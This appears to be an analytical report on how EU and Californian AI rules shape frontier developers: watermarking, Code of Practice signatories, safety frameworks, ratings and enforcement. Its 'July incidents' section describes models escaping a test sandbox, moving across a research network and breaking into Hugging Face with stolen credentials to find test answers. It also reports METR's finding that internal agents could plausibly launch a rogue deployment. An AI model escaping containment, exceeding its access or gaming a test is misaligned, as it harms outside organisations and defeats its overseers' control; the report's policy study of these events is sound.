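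The first result would flip if applying the safety measure outside Europe cost more than $500 million. That would happen if the measure cost more than 1.25 percent of the $40 billion in revenue there, or if it still cost 0.5 percent but that revenue grew beyond $100 billion. Gaining customers in Asia raises the cost of applying a European rule there, but not the cost of developing a separate European model. Fast growth outside Europe therefore makes separate versions more attractive, so a Brussels effect that holds for a developer today may not last.

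If a disclosure law makes a company publish a document on the open web, people everywhere can read it, so the company can't limit the disclosure to one market. The safety frameworks that California and New York require companies to publish work this way, although the power to enforce the promises in them stays local.

Regulators can also make it cheaper for a developer to comply everywhere at once by accepting a common report. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a hypothetical compliance team choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that other regulators would accept too. If five regulators each want a different report and each report costs $2 million, the company spends $10 million. If all five accept one common report that costs $4 million, the company saves $6 million. Christoph therefore wanted the AI Office to require a standard summary of every evaluation,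 covering the model version, the evaluators' access, their methods and statistical tests, and the hazards they assessed. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then apply its own threshold to the results without repeating the evaluation.

He expects this to appeal most to countries that import AI. A country that wants an AI industry may prefer its own scheme, even at a higher cost, because it wants to build up local evaluators.

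The rule leaves out a third possibility, which is to stay out of the strict market. A frontier developer is unlikely to give up all its European customers over one duty, but it may withhold a single feature if compliance would cost more than the profit that feature would earn in Europe. It can also make this choice temporarily by launching the feature there later.

### Anthropic's worldwide watermark

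Anthropic has openly applied an EU rule worldwide. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, including text. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would mark Claude's output "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide", according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The company said it had designed the change to meet Article 50.

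Files that Claude generates carry a digital signature, and its text carries a watermark. The watermark slightly alters which word fragments the model chooses, creating a pattern that software can detect but readers can't see. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the company applies the watermark at the model level, so it appears in text from every Claude product. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reported that it also covers developers who use the paid API and companies with enterprise contracts.

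Another possible explanation is a similar Californian law, which took effect on the same day, as the research centre CREATe at the University of Glasgow points out. That law may well have contributed to the marks on images and other media. But the version California enacted in 2024 covers only images, video and audio, so it can't explain the text watermark.

Slaughter and May suggest that Anthropic's decision to watermark text everywhere may have had more to do with saving compute than with the Act, because running a watermarked model for Europe and an unmarked one elsewhere would be expensive. This explanation is consistent with a Brussels effect. EU law gave Anthropic a reason to watermark text, and the expense of running two versions was a reason to do so everywhere, as the theory predicts.

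Separation would also be legally risky, because the Act covers output that people use in the EU. Text that someone generates in India may end up on a French website, and no provider can prevent that. Under the Commission's guidelines, such incidental or unforeseeable use should not by itself trigger the duties. But Slaughter and May find it unclear what a provider must do to rely on this, and marking all output avoids that uncertainty.

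The watermark also has drawbacks for people outside Europe. Many users objected that it interferes with the text, even if only marginally, and Axios notes that it can flag text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread. A developer soon released a tool that he says removes it. Anthropic evidently preferred annoying some users to offering a second version. The case is good evidence that an EU duty can change a frontier model's output worldwide, but this duty concerns labelling. A rule that made a model much slower, or removed an ability that customers pay for, would be a harder test.

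### Who signed the Code of Practice

If Iradukunda is right, the Code spreads only through the companies that follow it, so the list of signatories matters. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 at the start of August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. The Commission gives no reason for the difference.

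A second code, on marking AI-generated content, followed in 2026. About 190 organisations had signed it by early August, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the new rules.

| Developer | Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Code on marking AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | Not among the signatories Huxiu names |
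| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese model developers | Not signed | Not signed |

Amazon and Cohere have also signed the Code of Practice. Most of the remaining signatories are smaller companies or specialists, such as Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of its coverage.

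Companies that sign the EU code of practice can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The European Commission explains that a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. Slaughter and May add that providers feel pressure to sign from the AI Office and because competitors have signed. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

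Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Slaughter and May also conclude that the EU's codes seem to exceed the Act in many areas, while neither code counts as conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta later signed the marking code, which suggests that it objected to the Code's terms and not to codes in general.

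xAI took a middle course. It said that it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported, but it considered other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions excessive. It must therefore prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. For frontier safety its partial signature is worth as much as a full one, because it accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks.

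Chinese developers have not explained their absence so clearly. According to a Huxiu commentary, they are caught between two governments. Signing could help them sell in Europe but might prompt Beijing to restrict exports of their most advanced weights. Not signing exposes them to higher compliance costs and leaves them no say in how the EU applies the rules. Signatories have some say through a task force that the AI Office chairs.

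None of these refusals exempts a company from the Act, and signing the Code does not commit a company to follow it outside Europe. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. The match could have arisen because OpenAI adopted European rules for all its models, or because the Code drew on OpenAI's own framework, which is older.

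### Late launches and missing features

Companies have often treated Europe differently, but the best-known cases involve other laws:

| Product | What happened in Europe | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI blocked it in Italy for four weeks | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Reached the EU in July, two months after a launch in 180 countries | Data protection |
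| Apple Intelligence, 2024–25 | Reached iPhones in the EU about five months after American ones | Competition law, according to Apple |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models, 2024 | The licence excludes people and companies based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation; press reports pointed to data protection |

Italy's data protection authority objected that OpenAI lacked an adequate legal basis for using people's data and had not told them enough about it. OpenAI restored the service after adding an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. The authority also fined OpenAI €15 million, as Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*.

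Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to let rival products work with their own. It said this requirement could compromise its users' privacy and security. Apple was fighting the law and had an interest in blaming it, so its account calls for some caution, but nobody has traced the delay to the AI Act.

The AI Act is very unlikely to have directly caused any of these four, because its first bans did not apply until February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models did not apply until that August. Meta's case is the least certain, since the company may have had the coming Act in mind when it complained about unpredictable rules. Slaughter and May predict that the Act could lead some providers to delay features or withhold whole products, but they name no product.

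Companies have also made separate European versions before. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that some American companies redesigned only the services they offered in Europe after the EU passed its 2022 law on online platforms. A company can redesign a website for one region fairly cheaply.

American law caused the most abrupt withdrawal of a frontier model. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide, according to Huxiu. The administration later lifted the controls. At that month's G7 summit, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that a power to cut off access overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as their European customers. A developer's home government can evidently decide, without relying on market forces, which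 of the developer's models people in other countries may use.

These cases weaken the common inference that a developer will apply European rules everywhere because a second model costs too much. A developer that can't afford to build a separate European model can easily withhold its ordinary one from Europe for a few months. A strict rule then delays the European release without changing the model, unless the developer wants European revenue soon enough to change it.

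### What companies write about EU law

The Thomson Reuters Foundation conducted the widest survey of the Act's influence on companies, collecting data on 2,973 companies worldwide. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47 percent of those that cite the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation describes this as a Brussels effect that is visible but "not yet broad-based."

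The percentage sounds larger than the group it describes. Only 13 percent of the companies have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those cite the Act:

- companies with a framework: 0.13 × 2,973 ≈ 386
- of those, companies that cite the Act: 0.53 × 386 ≈ 205
- of those, companies based outside the EU: 0.47 × 205 ≈ 96

About 96 companies, or 3 percent of the sample, are foreign companies that cite the Act. About 34 of these (35 percent) are American, and nearly 40 percent are information technology firms.

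Hajdari first writes that these foreign companies are not legally required to follow the Act, but later acknowledges that it reaches beyond the EU. Many of the American companies in the group have a large European business, so they may cite the Act because it already applies to part of what they sell. That would be ordinary compliance rather than a Brussels effect. To find a Brussels effect, the foundation would need to compare what the same company does for customers inside and outside Europe.

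Citing a law is also much easier than complying with it. Foreign companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. This may only be because foreign companies with enough lawyers to discuss EU law also have enough staff to write a strategy. Fewer companies check what their AI systems do. Only 12.4 percent of companies worldwide require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those haven't worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

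Most companies in the sample use AI but don't develop frontier models, so the survey is at best indirect evidence about developers. Tao and colleagues looked more closely at developers, collecting 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 companies in five countries, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. They identified 3,463 changes between versions. Only Mistral, which is French, cited the AI Act.

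This doesn't show that the others ignored the Act. Privacy policies mostly explain what a company does with personal data, which the GDPR governs. The newest policies in the study also took effect in July 2025, just before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began. Tao and colleagues found that companies sometimes replaced the name of a specific law with a broader phrase. A company may still follow a law it has stopped naming, so counting citations can understate a law's influence as well as exaggerate it.

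Product launches and regulators' actions drove most of the changes, although companies often took some time to respond to a regulator. Many of the edits were in passages for particular countries or audiences. Christoph cites the GDPR as an example of a law that companies built into their systems worldwide, yet OpenAI maintains a separate privacy policy for Europe.

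## Have the rules changed how frontier models are built and released?

Frontier developers have had legal duties in the EU since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. These duties could affect what developers publish, how they test and protect their models, when they release them, and how fast the technology advances. The evidence of an effect is strongest for what developers publish and weakest for how fast the technology advances.

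It is hard to compare developers' practices before and after the rules because models became far more capable over the same months. A company may tighten its tests because of a law, an alarming result or a lawsuit. Nearly every leading developer has customers in Europe or California, so there is no unregulated group to compare them with.

### Safety frameworks before and after the laws

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the frameworks of nine developers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

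| Developer | Latest framework | Additions and strengths | Weakened or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026; Frontier Compliance Framework, March 2026 | Regular risk reports, some outside review; covers manipulation | Promise to pause alone became a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | No new version since the laws applied | May adjust requirements if competitors do less; leaders can override safety advisers |
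| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Adds manipulation, misalignment and in-house use | Dropped earlier pause commitments in effect; unclear who can stop a release |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | More detail on finding risks; covers loss of control | Weaker pause commitment; no board power over deployment |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Puts numbers on catastrophic misuse | No named decision-maker; thresholds don't control releases |
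| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | None published | | |

The clearest product of the new laws is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Its threshold for large-scale harm is close to California's definition of catastrophic risk, and it covers the four risks that the EU's Code makes compulsory. Anthropic also maintains its older policy, which still contains the company's own view of the most extreme dangers. In that policy, Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for outcomes far worse than the framework's threshold.

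xAI comes closest to having published only once obliged. Its framework is dated 18 days after the EU's duties began, but it had also promised one at the Seoul summit, so the law may only have hurried it along. Mistral made the same promise in Seoul and has published nothing. It may have given a framework to the AI Office, because the Code requires signatories to send their frameworks there.

The index links the fuller frameworks at all five companies to approaching legal deadlines. That can't be right for OpenAI, whose current framework predates the Code. This explanation fits Google DeepMind and Meta better, since both issued new versions after California's law took effect. However, more capable models would also have given them reason to revise.

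However, reviewers for the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. SB 53 could have contributed, since it gives companies a reason to set loose limits. But competition looks like the larger cause, because OpenAI added its clause about competitors before either the EU's or California's duties applied, and several companies explicitly mention what rivals do.

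### What the safety ratings show

The index also gives each company a score. For the 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five companies also answered a survey. The experts graded each area without fixed weights, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out that July, just before the EU's duties applied, so it provides a baseline.

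| Developer | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not listed | 0.87 | |
| Mistral | Not listed | 0.33 | |

Leaving out xAI, the American developers gained 0.18 points on average:

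(0.02 + 0.18 + 0.25 + 0.26) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.18

Z.ai and DeepSeek also gained 0.18 on average, though neither has a published framework and California's law is much less likely to apply to them. If the new laws had greatly improved safety practices, the American companies should have gained more than these two. Including xAI would reduce the American average to 0.03.

This is a crude test. Two Chinese companies make a very small comparison group, and they may have duties in Europe as well as at home. The institute has changed its indicators and panel. It also gave the 2026 reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, which may have made them more generous to Chinese companies. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, so part of its fall in score could reflect missing information. The scores measure what outsiders can see, so a company that told only the AI Office about a better test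 would not score higher.

In an edition from December 2025, between these two, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind led with grades of C+ or C, while the other five companies got a D or D-, Fortune (2025) reported. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed a lack of regulation. Over the next seven months, California's law took effect, Meta's grade rose, and the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

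Mistral came last despite being based in the EU. A French developer doesn't necessarily face stricter rules than a Californian one with French customers, because the EU's duties apply to any developer that sells there.

### Have tests and safeguards improved?

Meta ran more internal and external evaluations than before, and according to the index, the three leading companies documented their testing and worked with outside partners. These practices mostly continue what the leaders were already doing voluntarily. The new laws only lightly address the remaining gaps. No company had tested its flagship model in *human uplift trials*, which compare what people can do with and without the model's help. Almost none had a truly independent review of its evaluations, and some outside testers were paid by the developer they tested.

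A safeguard promised in a company's framework can also fail while the framework stays in force. Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the company's *classifiers*, the filters that detect dangerous requests, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap affected protection against chemical and biological misuse. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company revealed a good deal it didn't have to. Outsiders would know less about the failure if Anthropic had published only what the law required, and a company that publishes less may look safer than it is.

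### The July incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what happened:

1. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them.
2. The models ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service.
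3. They used the flaw to move between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access.
4. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in with stolen credentials, among other methods.

Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions during the intrusion, which it stopped on its own days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. That month, Anthropic also said its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

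### The EU's first use of its powers

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models and require companies to reduce risks, and in serious cases the EU can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Commission officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents on 31 July, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

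The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, mainly about safety and copyright. Such requests come before any decision to open a formal investigation.

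On 11 September a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission is asking leading developers about security, outside evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and whether the models run in environments they can't escape.

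As far as is known, regulators have so far only asked questions, and no fine or recall has been publicly reported. Even so, a developer that must explain its sandbox to a regulator has a reason to inspect it first. Outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic changed anything for that reason rather than because of the incidents themselves.

Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do with the answers. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers,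 which could help a small team decide what to investigate.

The best-known European case about a frontier developer's product began under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, rather than the AI Act. In January 2026 the Commission used the Digital Services Act to open a formal investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

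### An alleged breach in California

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that the model had reached that level but that OpenAI didn't appear to have added the safeguards before releasing it.

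OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that high cybersecurity risk alone doesn't trigger the extra safeguards. It also admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. If a company can decide what its promise means the same week it releases a model, the promise does little to restrain it. But before SB 53 made frameworks enforceable, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking its word.

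Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and no public action has followed. The lack of a lawsuit doesn't establish that OpenAI complied. The maximum penalty is also small, because legislators cut it from $10 million to $1 million during negotiations, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### Models that never go on sale

A developer can use its most capable model in-house for months before selling it, or never sell it. Such a model can write code, run experiments and access company systems that customers never use. METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

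California's rules cover developers' in-house use of their models more explicitly than the EU's do, both in safety frameworks and in the regular risk summaries that large developers send the state. Those summaries are confidential because legislators removed the underlying assessments from the public disclosure requirements. The state will publish only annual, anonymised totals of incidents, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

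KQED explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack because the hack caused none of the harms the law lists and happened during a safety evaluation. State senator Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, defended it as strong but said the work was not finished. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked legislators in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover monitoring during training and evaluation.

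In the EU, a developer's duties mostly depend on whether it has placed a model on the market. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, and lawyers quoted in coverage of the October requests say the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. The model rules also generally exclude purely internal use, unless it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. The Commission maintains that the Act gives it the powers it needs.

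The lawyers' case is strongest for a model that OpenAI never released and weaker for one already on the European market, because the Code requires signatories to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. Whether this applies to GPT-5.6 Sol depends partly on where OpenAI offered it, and the Commission wouldn't say which versions were available in the EU. A developer might also struggle to argue that in-house use is inessential if the model writes the code behind its commercial products.

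The companies' own frameworks can have the same gap. Anthropic's compliance framework mainly covers models that outsiders use. It may also apply to some internal uses, but the company is still developing a separate process for others. OpenAI reported to the index that outside testers finished one round of work only after staff had used the model widely for some time.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

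An outside review can find weaknesses in a company's account of its internal models. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's first report on such models, from February. METR found that the section on *automated R&D* (AI that does AI research) did not adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

The August report covered an unreleased model as well as the ones on sale. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its best tests for automated R&D had *saturated*, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products. The company said AI made its research significantly faster,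 but not yet twice as fast.

In November METR reviewed that report too and said it understated the acceleration. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to help from AI.

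METR's estimate doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR's estimate came a couple of months later and compared the models' recent improvement with an earlier period. But a government that received only a summary from Anthropic would have seen the lower estimate of the risk. METR could challenge that estimate because Anthropic gave it access. Readers still can't fully check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. A regulator with the power to demand the unredacted data wouldn't have to take either estimate on trust.

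### Release decisions

In April 2026 Anthropic voluntarily limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. The model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working attacks without human guidance, some for under $50. Epoch AI later concluded that Mythos's ability to exploit vulnerabilities was about seven months ahead of trend, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

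Neither SB 53 nor any other state law required Anthropic to limit access. The EU's duties applied, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until August. Anthropic may have acted because of its safety framework, the reputational damage a public release could have caused, or the prospect of lawsuits. It may also have expected future regulation, but we can't separate that motive from the others using the public record.

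Companies made other concessions before they had to. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, as IAPP reported, and Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Both knew that the EU would soon be able to demand access, so the law may have influenced their decisions. But companies can refuse to give voluntary access, and the documents that the AI Office found insufficient in October were also provided voluntarily.

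Government intervention in releases has mostly come through export controls, such as those that took Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, offline in June. Similar restrictions later applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. No comparable order under the AI Act or SB 53 has become public. If either law has delayed a frontier model, the delay probably came from extra internal testing, which outsiders would struggle to see.

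### Did the rules slow progress?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026, when the EU's and California's duties both applied, as in the earlier period. This speedup alone does not show that the rules were harmless to innovation or that they achieved nothing.

The first conclusion fails because nobody knows how fast progress would have been without the rules. Suppose, to invent a figure, that models would have improved 2.2 times as fast as before. If the rules cut this to 2.0, they slowed progress by about 9 percent:

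(2.2 − 2.0) ÷ 2.2 ≈ 0.09

Observers would see only that progress had doubled. More computing power and AI help with research could easily hide a slowdown of that size, and could also hide a larger one.

The main laws require companies to assess and manage risks. None of them limits how fast a company may improve its models, so the second conclusion is wrong about their purpose. The laws could make models safer without changing the speed of progress. Faster progress does make a fixed reporting schedule less useful, though. If models improve twice as fast, a report every three months covers as much change as a report every six months used to. Saturated tests add to the problem because regulators learn less from a developer's measurements, even when it files on time.

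### Who can afford to comply?

Developers rarely publish what they spend on compliance, and their training costs are mostly private too. A rough calculation at California's threshold gives a sense of scale. Assume that an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations then takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours

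That costs about $139 million, not counting salaries, failed runs and experiments. If a compliance team cost $25 million a year, an invented figure, it would add 18 percent to the cost of that run. For a run ten times as large, it would add less than 2 percent. The same team would cost 5 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, and about 0.06 percent at one with $40 billion.

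Costs that don't grow with a company's size favour large companies, which is why some people complain that regulation protects incumbents. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that OpenAI's call for a stronger SB 53 might help it keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI may have had other motives, because it had just had a serious incident and supporting a tougher law could reassure regulators and investors. It had also opposed SB 53 a year earlier, which would be odd if it had always seen the law as protection from competition.

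California's revenue threshold spares nearly all start-ups the heavier duties, which weakens the complaint that AI rules keep out small competitors. But a company just above the threshold takes on all of them at once. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk have no such revenue exemption, so they could weigh more on a small developer with a large model. Still, a frontier training run already requires far more money than most start-ups can raise. The need for chips and talent probably keeps out more competitors than paperwork does, unless legislators add duties that use up much of a small developer's lead on a new model, such as months of outside testing.
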